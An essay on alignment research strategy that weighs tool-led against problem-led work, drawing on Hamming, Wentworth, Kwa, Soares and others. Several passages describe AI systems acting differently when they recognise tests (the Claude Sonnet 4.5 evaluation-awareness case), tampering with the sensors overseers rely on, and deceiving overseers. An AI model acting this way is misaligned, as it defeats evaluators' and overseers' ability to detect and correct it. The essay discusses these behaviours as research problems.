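# Tool-Led Alignment Research: Whether to Start from Methods That Already Give Results

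## What it means to start from a tool, and why alignment makes the choice hard

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people want. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, describes the difficulty by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". For example, a system rewarded for clean sensor readings may learn to interfere with the sensors. Most of the worry is about systems more capable than today's, because people can usually correct a weak system that misbehaves but might not be able to correct a strong one.

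Alignment researchers disagree about where a project should begin. In tool-led research, they choose a question because a method they already have can make progress on it. In problem-led research, they choose the question first and then look for a method or invent one. Every science has both approaches, and in most sciences a bad choice between them does limited harm, because researchers can eventually run an experiment on the thing they want to understand and find out which work was unproductive. The choice is harder in alignment because researchers mostly can't run that experiment.

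### Why nobody can test the target

Researchers cannot test a method on the future system they want it to keep honest, so they use a stand-in: a current language model, a small network deliberately trained to misbehave, or a mathematical model of an idealised agent. Each stand-in differs from the future system in ways that nobody can yet measure.

Waiting for the target to arrive would not fully solve this, because a capable system may pass a test without having the property that the test is for. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it behaves as it does. The AI company Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising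 tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and in tests it chose the most ethical action. An Anthropic team under Jack Lindsey then subtracted a pattern associated with recognising a test from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the awareness, so 8% is not a reliable measurement either.

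John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who argues for problem-led work, describes a more extreme case in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). If a system can tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, some failures become undetectable. Researchers then can't rely on trying something, seeing it fail and fixing it, or on any training signal that depends on the sensors.

Some alignment work does get feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith separates the work that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods from the remainder, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". Almost every experiment involves both kinds, though. Anyone can check that a detector scores 95% on some data set, but the score doesn't help with the conceptual judgement of whether that data set resembles the future case.

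### One question from two ends

Suppose the question is whether a future model will deceive its overseers.

One researcher has spent years training probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. She narrows the question to whether a probe can detect from the activations that the model is lying. She collects a few thousand factual questions, instructs the model to answer half of them truthfully and half falsely, and records the activations at one layer as a vector *h*. She then fits a vector of weights *w* and a threshold *b* so that *w·h* is above *b* for the false answers and below it for the true ones, and tests the probe on topics left out of the training data. Within weeks she has an accuracy figure, and even a failure is informative. If the probe works on geography but fails on chemistry, it has probably picked up something specific to geography.

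However, her model lied because she told it to. People fear a model that would lie on its own initiative, to overseers whose reactions it could predict, and perhaps after training that had punished it for getting caught. It is an open question whether both kinds of lie leave the same trace in the activations, and her accuracy figure is not evidence either way.

Her colleague starts by asking what deception is. A false statement isn't enough, because a model can be mistaken or can be speaking as a character in a story. It isn't necessary either, since a model can mislead by choosing which truths to tell. He tries the definition that a system deceives an overseer when it acts to give the overseer a false belief, and does so because that belief serves something the system is aiming at. He then has to work out what each part of this means for a neural network, including what it is for a network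 to aim at something or to represent another party's belief, and how the computation would show that the network acted for that reason. He looks for a method only after this, and there may not be one. After a year he could have a much sharper question but no method to run, and so no results that would have shown him if his definition went wrong in the second month.

These descriptions are exaggerated, and competent researchers do some of both. They differ most clearly when the probe stops working. A tool-led researcher then looks for another question that probes can answer, while a problem-led researcher drops the probe and keeps working on the same question.

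### Hamming's test

Both camps appeal to Hamming (1986), *You and Your Research*, a talk on why so few scientists make significant contributions. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, described joining the chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were doing their work at Bell Labs if it was unimportant and would lead to nothing important, and after that he had to find other people to eat with.

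He then warned his audience to be careful about what they called an "important problem". Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each guarantee a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time. He didn't consider them important because nobody had a way to approach them. In his view, a problem is important because "you have a reasonable attack", rather than because solving it would have large consequences.

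Hamming did not keep to this definition. A little later in the talk, he said that great scientists have 10 to 20 important problems "for which they are looking for an attack", and that they drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. By the strict definition, which requires an attack, those problems are not important yet. Hamming was therefore also using "important" in a looser sense, which requires only that a problem matter and that somebody keep looking for an attack on it.

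Wentworth's *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of prompts for finding a field's bottlenecks, ends with Hamming's lunch-table questions and his remark that important work is unlikely to come from unimportant problems. It omits Hamming's condition that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth says "Tackle The Hamming Problems" is probably the most important advice for marginal researchers, roughly the next people to join the field.

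A commenter under *Research Hamming Questions* supplied the missing passage and drew an awkward consequence from it. If existing theoretical work, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is) and corrigibility (the property of accepting correction), does not count as a reasonable attack, then Hamming would not regard alignment as an important problem. Someone replied that they broadly agreed, but that Hamming's scheme does not quite fit a field with no settled paradigm. They suggested that researchers in such a field can pick a problem that would be easy if they really understood the subject, and try to solve it to learn from the attempt.

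In the comments on another post, *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, one reader answered the title with Hamming's line about attacks, and another replied that the two rules complement each other. They do if somebody has an attack on the hardest part. If nobody does, following the title means working on the hardest part anyway, while following Hamming means working on something else. Many alignment researchers believe they are in this situation. In the discussion of *The Hamming Question*, one participant wrote that no reasonable attack on alignment existed, but that the stakes were so great that people had to ask which attacks were relatively reasonable and try anyway. Another took Hamming to mean that tractability matters as much as importance.

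A third comment in that discussion was that scientific problems can usually wait if scientists neglect them. It was about science in general, but it may be the most useful comment for alignment. Physicists lose little by leaving antigravity to a later century. But if very capable AI arrives before anyone has a way to attack the alignment problem, researchers will have waited too long. Hamming's strict test suits problems that can wait, but it gives much less guidance about urgent ones.

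AI researchers at large seem to have reached a verdict close to that of the strict test. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 41% of respondents called Russell's alignment problem very important, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. People would answer this way if they thought the problem had large consequences but no known way to attack it, or if they thought the danger was decades off.

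### The streetlight, and the wrong key

Critics of tool-led work illustrate their fear with the story of a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* with this story. He uses "streetlighting" to mean working on easy problems instead of the plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He thinks most of the field does this, in large part because easy projects yield outputs and outputs keep people funded.

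One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The streetlight story cannot settle this disagreement, because in the story the keys are known to be in the park. In alignment, much of the dispute is about where the keys are, and someone who has no idea where they fell could sensibly start looking where there is light.

Problem substitution is the narrower fault of solving an easier problem while believing, or letting others believe, that it is the original one. The drunk does not do this, since he knows where he lost his keys and tells the policeman when asked. He would be doing it if he found some other key under the lamp and walked home sure that it would open his door.

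In the deception example, substitution happens when "this probe detects lies that a model tells on instruction" becomes "this probe detects deception". This can happen without dishonesty. Researchers include the qualification in the methods section but leave it out of the abstract, and it is lost by the time a company decides what to rely on. Anthropic would have made the same mistake with Sonnet 4.5 if it had taken the 0% at face value. The mistake also occurs in problem-led work, when people treat a theorem about deception by an idealised agent as if it were about deception by the networks that companies build.

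Changing the problem can be reasonable, and Hamming recommended it. On one military job, he was already getting the answers by a crude method when he decided that the real task was to show that a digital machine could beat analog computers at the kind of work they were built for. He reworked the method to do this, and it was known by his name for years. He knew he had changed the problem and could explain the new one's purpose.

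Researchers can openly simplify a problem in several ways, which permit different conclusions. A reduction replaces problem P with problem Q and supplies an argument that a solution to Q gives a solution to P under stated assumptions. A relaxation drops some of P's constraints, leaving an easier problem that any solution to P would also solve. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models, used as evidence of progress towards a goal nobody can yet test.

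The same probe could serve in any of these roles, depending on what the researcher claims about it. If she assumes that no system can deceive without internally representing the false belief it is about to cause, then a reliable detector of that representation would catch deception. This is a reduction, and critics can challenge its assumption. If she asks only for a method that works on current models, she has a relaxation, because a method that worked on every model would also work on these. If she treats the probe's accuracy as a sign of progress towards catching deception in deployed systems, she has a proxy task. The DeepMind team calls the goal behind such a task its North Star. If she doesn't state a claim, readers will infer their own, which will often be too strong.

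### Three positions

Researchers who start from tools think that a method that works to some extent on real models produces results and corrections, and that a good statement of the problem tends to emerge late from that work. They take seriously Hamming's idea of an "attack", a reasonable way to start on a problem, and suspect that working on a question without one mostly produces more discussion.

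Researchers who start from the problem hold that easy progress is poor evidence of relevance, and that no number of successes elsewhere will remove the hard part. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) describes their target as designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, that does what humans would want it to do. It calls this so hard that its author doesn't especially recommend trying, and would rather see research on AGI capabilities stop.

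Nanda's team at DeepMind takes a third position, which is to fix the goal and use tests to choose the tool. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. As Nanda describes the change, it now works directly on problems on the critical path to AGI going well and measures its progress on proxy tasks. It also picks those problems by comparative advantage, so the skills its members built up with their old tools still influence what they work on.

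The three camps disagree about whether results from familiar tools eventually lead to better questions or only to more results of the same kind. They also disagree about whether the feedback a tool gives reflects progress on the original problem, and how thoroughly a researcher must justify substituting an easier problem for a harder one. All three face time pressure, since a theory that needs twenty years is of little use if the systems it is meant for arrive in five. AI systems that do research could shorten the wait, but Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or proof, and that is largely the work that already has good tools.

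## The case for starting from tools

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, wrote one of the longest replies to Wentworth's charge that most of the field works where progress is easy. Kwa calls much of this behaviour "an efficient way to prioritize problems by tractability" and thinks it is harmful only to the extent that researchers cannot also prioritise by relevance. In a review of *The Field of AI Alignment* a year later, he wrote that he basically still stood by his reply. The reply contains three arguments for starting with what one can do, and others in the discussion made two more.

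### Worries that nobody can work on yet

Kwa first argues that many entries on critics' lists of "core hard problems", which they accuse the field of avoiding, may be true but don't give a researcher anything specific to work on. These entries are observations that some structure is missing, or very general warnings about what might happen. He takes three examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk: nobody knows what goes on inside the huge arrays of numbers that make up a neural network; training a system on an objective does not in general give it that objective as its own goal; and people cannot inspect an advanced system's output and tell whether the consequences will be good.

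Kwa contrasts these worries with problems people can work on, such as unlearning, which means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This definition lets researchers test a method by retraining the model from scratch without those data and measuring how far the edited model differs from the retrained one. He concludes that the unit of progress is a method that solves a well-defined problem and will also be useful in an alignment plan that scales to much stronger systems.

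A method can easily meet the first of these conditions and fail the second. Even perfect unlearning might offer little protection, because a system clever enough to be dangerous could work out the deleted facts from the ones that remain. Kwa himself says that people turned the worry about inscrutable networks into a subfield, interpretability, where very smart people often get lost in "dozens of blind alleys of irrelevance".

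So someone has to turn a worry into a question before anyone can make progress on it, but they don't need a tool to do that. The researcher who spent a year trying to define deception was attempting it without one. A method does help researchers notice early when a question is too vague to answer, but it also tempts them to ask only questions the method can answer. Even when a question is precise, researchers may not know how to answer it. Kwa also gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians could state exactly from the seventeenth century but could not prove until the 1990s.

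### Disagreement about which parts are hard

Theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are. Nate Soares of MIRI points to the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Wentworth's example is sensor tampering. Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team, published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Kwa infers that most people's views of the problem are wrong, and that anyone who stays loyal to one of them may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. He guesses that such loyalty has done as much harm among alignment researchers as streetlighting. His example is decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He thinks it once took about 30% of researchers' time, though he asked readers to correct that figure if it was wrong.

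The inference is somewhat hasty, because two lists can differ when each is incomplete, and the sharp left turn and sensor tampering could both be real obstacles. Christiano's list is better evidence, because he and Yudkowsky contradict each other and cannot both be right. The field's history also offers some support. Gavin Leech, introducing a review of current research agendas, wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. Researchers could have learned from failure, or funding and fashion could have changed. Either way, someone who had committed to a single agenda at the start of those five years would probably have found few colleagues still working on it by the end.

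This is a good argument for holding any view of the problem loosely, but people can be just as loyal to a tool. Kwa's example of good practice is Redwood Research, a safety organisation that gave up interpretability. He says it did so because other plans had come to seem viable, and explaining enough of an AI system's thinking to solve alignment seemed too hard. Redwood considered both relevance and tractability, whereas people who judge only by tractability might have kept going as long as the work produced papers.

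His example of bad practice supports his case less than it seems to. In a footnote he recalls that around 2012 MIRI's leaders believed several problems had to be solved, and that they concentrated on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire researchers for. If he remembers correctly, the field's best-known long commitment to a theoretical problem began partly as a choice based on available skills.

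### Solving an easier version first

Wentworth lists some of the things researchers tell themselves after turning away from a hard problem, such as that it is impossible without a certain simplifying assumption, or that they are working on an easier version which will still make useful marginal progress. Kwa replies that making simplifying assumptions and solving easier versions are both ordinary problem-solving. He says that simplifying assumptions are a crucial part of understanding the problem, which is the first step in the mathematician George Pólya's well-known method, and that solving easier versions has a great track record in complicated engineering.

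One of Pólya's examples shows when this works. The task is to find the diagonal of a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*. A student who is stuck can ignore the height *c* and find the diagonal of the rectangular base, which by Pythagoras is √(*a*² + *b*²). That diagonal and the height are the short sides of another right-angled triangle, so the same theorem gives the answer, √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). The easier problem helps because solving the harder one takes the same step twice.

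Suppose a researcher is trying to get a system to report what it knows, and assumes that the system will never tamper with its sensors. She may solve this easier problem, but tampering was the difficulty in the original one, and she can't solve that by applying her solution again. She might still learn something, for instance that honest reporting is hard even with trustworthy sensors. Pólya's method therefore supports simplifying a problem when the researcher has some idea how to use the simpler solution to solve the original, and alignment researchers often don't have one.

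Kwa accepts part of this. He says researchers "just have to solve the hard version eventually" unless alignment turns out to be easy, which he thinks is quite possible but a bad thing to plan on. He is also reluctant to rely on near-term AI systems to solve the harder problems for us, though he sees other good reasons to study such systems, because they carry their own risks and people will probably use them to help oversee stronger ones. He adds that authors very commonly exaggerate how valid their assumptions are, and that he has probably done so himself.

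### Footholds come from borrowed tools

Wentworth also considers tools important for solving hard problems. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc because, in his experience, they see starting points where others see none. When someone doubted that alignment needed that kind of intelligence, he answered that he had mostly meant the large amount of applied mathematics that physicists know. The usual way to find a starting point, he wrote, is to notice an analogy with something familiar and try "borrowing tools that work on that other thing".

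This is only a partial concession by the leading critic of streetlighting, because Wentworth's physicist already has the hard problem in mind when she goes through her tools. She uses methods from elsewhere to work on a question that does not depend on them. Einstein's work on gravity is a good example of this. A participant in the same discussion mentioned the help he got from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. Einstein had been trying to reconcile gravity with relativity for several years before Grossmann pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces, which others had developed for their own reasons. That geometry made the theory possible, but if Einstein had chosen his question to suit the mathematics he knew in 1907, he might never have needed it.

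The argument does undermine the idea that a problem-led researcher can postpone learning methods until the problem is clear, because someone who knows few methods sees few analogies. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who builds mathematical theories of agents, made a related criticism of MIRI, which had once funded her. She faulted it for engaging too little with earlier research and for "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers". The phrase can mean that MIRI had a favourite method and looked for problems to apply it to, which would fit Kwa's story about decision theory. It can also mean that MIRI collected problems and neglected methods. On either reading, she thinks MIRI should have looked for more methods.

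Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that her own programme starts from existing mathematics, namely classical reinforcement learning theory, which studies how an agent can learn from rewards, and AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, and it treats itself as outside the world it is learning about. Kosoy looks for what such theories lack and tries to supply it. One of her additions, infra-Bayesianism, replaces the agent's single probability distribution with a set of distributions, so that the agent can act sensibly when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right.

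She also leaves deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, out of the programme's focus because nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works. This is a tool-led reason, and a critic could say that she is choosing what to study by what she can prove theorems about. Her other reason comes from the problem, because she wants a theory general enough to cover people as well as machines. She may need such a theory to define what it means for an AI system to learn human values. Her work shows that theorists can be as tool-led as experimenters, and that one researcher can have both kinds of reason for the same choice.

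### The precedent of scaling

The remaining argument, which Leo Gao made in reply to Wentworth, is an analogy with research on AI capabilities. He recalled that for years, specialists in language and vision insisted that neural networks were missing the true essence of language. They said the networks had learned syntax without meaning, or had no model of the world, so making them larger was not progress towards real intelligence. Gao thinks this belief was reasonable at the time, since the networks were shallow in many ways. But it became harder to defend as the networks grew, and the approaches that aimed at intelligence more directly did no better. He concludes that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on its hardest part.

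Gao reckons that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building AGI, and that capabilities research advanced alarmingly fast anyway. A critic therefore can't show that a field is failing by pointing to its bad papers, though Gao doesn't infer that most alignment work is good. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on how few people work seriously on the problem, takes the analogy with capabilities research further. Its author notes that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects people to align deep learning systems in a similar way.

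Wentworth granted that indirect progress is possible and proposed a test for it. The work must be general and robust enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem, by which time several other things will have changed in ways nobody can yet predict. A probe that works only on one family of models would fail if the full solution required a different kind of model.

Gao applied the test to capabilities research. When OpenAI's language model GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns in 2019, people could have asked whether this was a first step towards general reasoning or a trick that a real solution would make obsolete. He said that the question was completely unsettled then, and that interpretability is in a similar position now. Wentworth mostly agreed, and said that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten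 times as much time as there seems to be. So he accepts that a field full of experiments on present-day networks can pass his test, although he considers its culture quite different from that of most empirical alignment work.

The analogy is weaker as a forecast. People remember scaling because it succeeded after being dismissed, but many other approaches deserved to be dismissed. The people who bet on scaling could also train a larger model and measure directly whether it had become better at predicting text and answering questions, whereas alignment researchers mostly cannot measure what they care about.

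Capabilities researchers also had decades to fail. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is the activation function, the simple operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input. For decades most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped curves whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers and multiplies it by this slope at each one, so ten layers of sigmoids can shrink the signal by a factor of about a million (4¹⁰) unless large weights make up for it. The later replacement, max(*x*, 0), is simpler and has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive input. Yudkowsky fears that alignment researchers will still be using their equivalent of sigmoids on "the first critical try", when failure would leave nobody able to try again.

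Another participant quoted the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun's remark that the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before the theory of optics. A similar reply applies, since engineers could learn from boilers that exploded, while alignment researchers would have few tries at getting a powerful system right. But problem-led work faces the same shortage, because an untested theory would also meet its first real case then. Tool-led researchers can at least practise on weaker systems, though the value of that practice depends on how closely those systems resemble the powerful one.

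### Relevance times progress

All these arguments raise the question of how much relevance a researcher should give up for faster progress. A crude way to compare two projects is to multiply each project's progress by its relevance, the share of that progress that carries over to the original problem. The numbers below are invented.

| Line of work | Relevance | Progress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
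| Tool-led | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tool-led, less relevant than hoped | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Direct, with a one-in-five chance of being the right problem | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In the first two rows, the tool-led project makes five times as much useful progress as the direct project, even though 95% of its progress is wasted. If its relevance is ten times lower, it makes half as much useful progress as the direct project. The two are equal when the tool-led project's relevance is 0.01. The last row accounts for disagreement among theorists by giving the direct project only a one-in-five chance of being aimed at a real bottleneck. Its expected useful progress is then lower than even that of the less relevant tool-led project. People who make this comparison often give the direct project a relevance of 1 without asking whether it is based on a correct view of the problem.

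A commenter on *Classification of AI alignment research*, a newcomer's attempt to rank the field's projects, argued that relevance nearly always dominates. The commenter said that because the world is high-dimensional, one unit of progress in the best direction is worth more than a thousand in a random useful direction. If research could move in *d* independent directions, a step of length 1 in a random direction would typically move about 1/√*d* along any particular one. With 400 directions that is 0.05, as in the first row of the table, and with 40,000 it is 0.005. A factor of a thousand requires a million directions. Nobody knows the right number for alignment, and researchers with any judgement do better than chance. The commenter also allowed that tractability is some evidence of importance, though not necessarily much.

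Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the same discussion that working on the right problem matters this much. But he had also objected that the newcomer considered only importance when arguing for theory. He wrote that tractability and the number of people already working on a problem have to count too, unless more practical work has literally zero use for aligning superintelligent systems.

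Kwa's earlier work implies a limit on how much tractability can favor the tool-led line. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), he assumed that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, typically around 10%. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get a tenth of the way. A problem ten times easier would be solved by a single doubling. He thought few problems lie outside these limits. He was comparing whole causes rather than research projects, but if the range is similar for projects, the table already gives the tool-led line the largest advantage it could normally have, a factor of 100 in progress. Any well-aimed direct project more than 100 times as relevant would still beat it.

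He made an exception for problems with no feasible plan of attack, and many people would put the core of alignment in that group. If so, progress from working on it directly might be far below 0.1, and the tool would be the better choice at almost any relevance above zero. By this arithmetic, the people most pessimistic about attacking the hard problem directly have the most reason to work on something else.

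Multiplication also assumes that partial progress has partial value. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a railway. If the builders know that work will stop before the line is complete, the next 1% of track is worth nothing. If alignment is like this, ten units of progress on one stretch and a tenth of a unit on the hardest stretch are both worthless unless somebody finishes the rest of the line. It would be better to ask how much each project raises the chance that the whole line opens. Wentworth's test suits this case because a section of track is useful only if the finished line will run through it.

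The weakest point in the case for tools is that somebody has to estimate relevance, and informed people's estimates are very far apart. Gao named four kinds of empirical work, besides interpretability, that he thought plausibly good:

- training small models to have a feared flaw in order to study it
- finding out when trained behaviour carries over to new situations
- building reward models that stay accurate when another system tries hard to exploit them
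- helping people supervise work that they could not check unaided

Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning systems much smarter than people. He said some version of each might help, but he had never heard of anyone working on such a version, though he soon made an exception for a mathematical approach to how networks generalise. If Gao put the relevance of such work at 0.05 and Wentworth put it at 0.0005, they could agree about every result it produced and still disagree about whether anyone should do it.

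Kwa wants the field to reward people for working out whether other people's research would help with superintelligence, which might narrow the gap. Another reviewer of Wentworth's post thinks people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the problem, and would rather the field aim at deep scientific understanding. This approach avoids having to quantify relevance, but researchers would still need to develop their taste, and in most sciences they do so by finding out which of their guesses were wrong.

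## The case for starting from the problem

Researchers who start from the problem accept that scientists learn by finding out which of their guesses were wrong, but they doubt that alignment researchers find this out. They think people in the field mostly learn which guesses lead to a paper. Wentworth explains this in two parts in *The Field of AI Alignment*, and the first part doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

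### How easy work fills a field

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with recent computer science degrees and short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its sensors mislead the people watching. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she has no traction on it and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on. His funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is making progress on something, but not whether it matters to humanity's survival.

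This can change a field quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty people start on the easy problem and fifty on the hard one. Each year, four in five people continue on the easy problem and one in five on the hard one. After three years, about 26 people are left on the easy problem and probably nobody on the hard one. Even if everyone judged their own prospects accurately, the field has lost most of what Alice and people like her learned about the hard problem.

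Wentworth allows that the easy problems could still be the right ones. But if his model is right, easy problems would come to dominate the field whether or not they mattered, so neither their popularity nor a steady supply of papers about them shows that they matter.

He thinks selection also affects what AI companies believe. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers. One says that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views, read generously, sometimes permit racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views as company policy, and the version that spreads through the company is even more permissive. A researcher at that company who carefully starts from the problem could still be relying on a description of it that her employer found convenient.

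### Turning away from a blank wall

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems. His third character, Carol, is studying Alice's problem when she runs into sensor tampering. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. Within seconds she sees she has no idea where to begin and goes back to something easier.

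The researcher comes up with her reasons afterwards, such as the simplifying assumptions and easier versions of the problem that Kwa defends. Wentworth thinks she usually gives no reason at all. Her friends and colleagues act as if her work is useful, so she never asks whether it brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligent system.

If Carol flinched from the hard problem first and found her reason for avoiding it afterward, she will soon replace that reason when someone refutes it, so a better argument is unlikely to bring her back. Wentworth therefore puts more hope in recruiting people with a physicist's skills than in persuading people like Carol. He also wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that their colleagues reward progress on the hard problem.

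The evidence for flinching is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably did what Carol does, adding an assumption and declaring the level impossible without it. This mistake is easier to spot in a puzzle game because every level has a solution. Nobody knows whether the problem of sensor tampering has one, and a researcher who gave up on it after a year of hard thought might give the same reasons as Carol.

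Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking and that this is unfair. One reviewer disliked the "armchair psychologizing" and said Wentworth had also got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A researcher could usefully watch for the flinch in herself, but suspecting it in others is a poor reason to dismiss their work.

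### What a method leaves out

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth argues that researchers lose years by avoiding a hard part of a problem, because when the workaround fails, the hard part is still there and nobody understands it any better. He thinks this is why alignment research mostly doesn't build on earlier alignment research. He sees some value in trying naive ideas, mainly because researchers learn where the hard parts are by watching such ideas repeatedly fail in the same place.

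A tool can also keep its user from seeing part of the problem. Some interpretability methods trace which units of a network feed into which, while others look for meaningful directions in activation space or break the weight matrices into simpler ones. Wentworth points out that someone using one of these methods will typically miss structure that another would find.

Suppose a network represents two quantities, *x* and *y*, using two neurons. The first neuron's activation is *x* + *y* and the second's is *x* − *y*. A researcher who groups neurons by their connections will find that both neurons depend on both quantities, and may conclude that the network mixes them together. But the sum of the two activations is 2*x* and the difference is 2*y*, so a researcher looking for directions could separate the quantities at once. The network would look more tangled to the first researcher than it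 is, and she couldn't tell from her results that she had chosen the wrong method.

Wentworth would rather derive the categories than assume them. He passes on a suggestion to change one recognisable thing in the environment and see what changes in the trained network. In the example, changing *x* alone moves both neurons by the same amount, which suggests that *x* corresponds to their sum.

Problem-led researchers run a similar risk with definitions. A commenter on Wentworth's post warned that people become attached to a neat formal version of an idea and stop noticing what it leaves out. For instance, someone who defines deception as acting to give an overseer a false belief could overlook a system that keeps its overseers too confused to believe anything in particular. Wentworth replied that when no formal version is right, the concepts were usually confused to begin with. That may be true,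 but it doesn't help someone who is already too attached to a definition to see what it misses.

The same commenter asked what to do if the hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is. Computer scientists have often found that an impossibility proof only forces them to reframe the problem a little. Such a proof would also have given Alice something to show her funders.

### A plan that contains the problem

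In 2022 Soares went through more than ten alignment plans and asked whether each would help with the sharp left turn. His clearest criticism is of a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, which he associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the training worked, people could ask a system whether it was plotting to deceive them and how to fix that.

Soares compares this with the artificially simple goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a tetrahedral lattice, and developers could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many environments. But Soares thinks nobody knows how to ensure that the AI would still pursue diamond once its abilities extended far beyond its training. His analogy is that evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans later invented birth control.

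Truth is a much harder target than diamond. Developers would have to settle what the operators understood from an answer, which ways of translating an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what the system may honestly omit. They would also need everything the diamond project needs, above all a way to keep a very capable system directed at a concept they have chosen. That was the original problem, so the proposal replaces it with a harder problem that includes it. The proposal would help only if truthfulness survived the left turn more easily than other goals do, and Soares says Cotton-Barratt raised that possibility only when prompted.

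Soares warns that the people in his dialogues are imaginary and that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans. The truthfulness paper has an appendix on alignment, whose main author replied that truthfulness was never a plan for the central problems. The appendix had predicted that work on truthfulness would meet many of the same difficulties, and part of the interest was in governance. Another commenter questioned the comparison with diamond, because a goal that is simpler to define may not be simpler to train a system to pursue. For example, a technique for keeping a system aimed at what people want might depend on having people to ask, which would make it useless for diamond.

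The criticism also depends on the sharp left turn. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers whose views Soares had caricatured, gave Soares's picture a probability of perhaps 20%. Even 20% would justify having some people work on the problem, and Soares's main complaint is that so few do, which is why he predicts "death by problem not assailed". He would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans that would each solve the problem if they succeeded, even if he doubted every one. He doesn't insist on theory, and would count an interpretability project as a real attempt if it aimed at the sharp left turn.

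### Problems that are hard to show to anyone

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the core problem, published advice in November 2025 for people who want to attempt it. He says the most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning roughly that other people can't easily see what the problem is or whether anyone is making progress on it. Researchers who work on them are therefore likely to get less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators. If he is right, Alice's difficulty was to be expected, because people working on the most important problems tend to have the least to show.

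He also thinks that researchers who discuss only tidy empirical or mathematical questions will keep working on what is easy to study rather than what matters, because minds are too big, complex and alien to understand that way. This objection applies to much of alignment theory as well as to experiments, since a theorem about an idealised agent is as tidy as a probe's accuracy score.

Instead of measurement, he recommends a game in which one player proposes a design for a safe AGI and another looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. He advises beginners to use mostly complete designs, because someone who studies a single component can always assume that another component will handle the difficulty. After each failure, the players should generalise boldly, for example to the claim that no design can work without a certain property, and then attack that claim too.

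When problems are illegible, a deep one and a confused one can look the same to outsiders, and possibly to the person working on them. Benson-Tilsen is open about this, saying that he has mentored people on the hard problem with unknown success.

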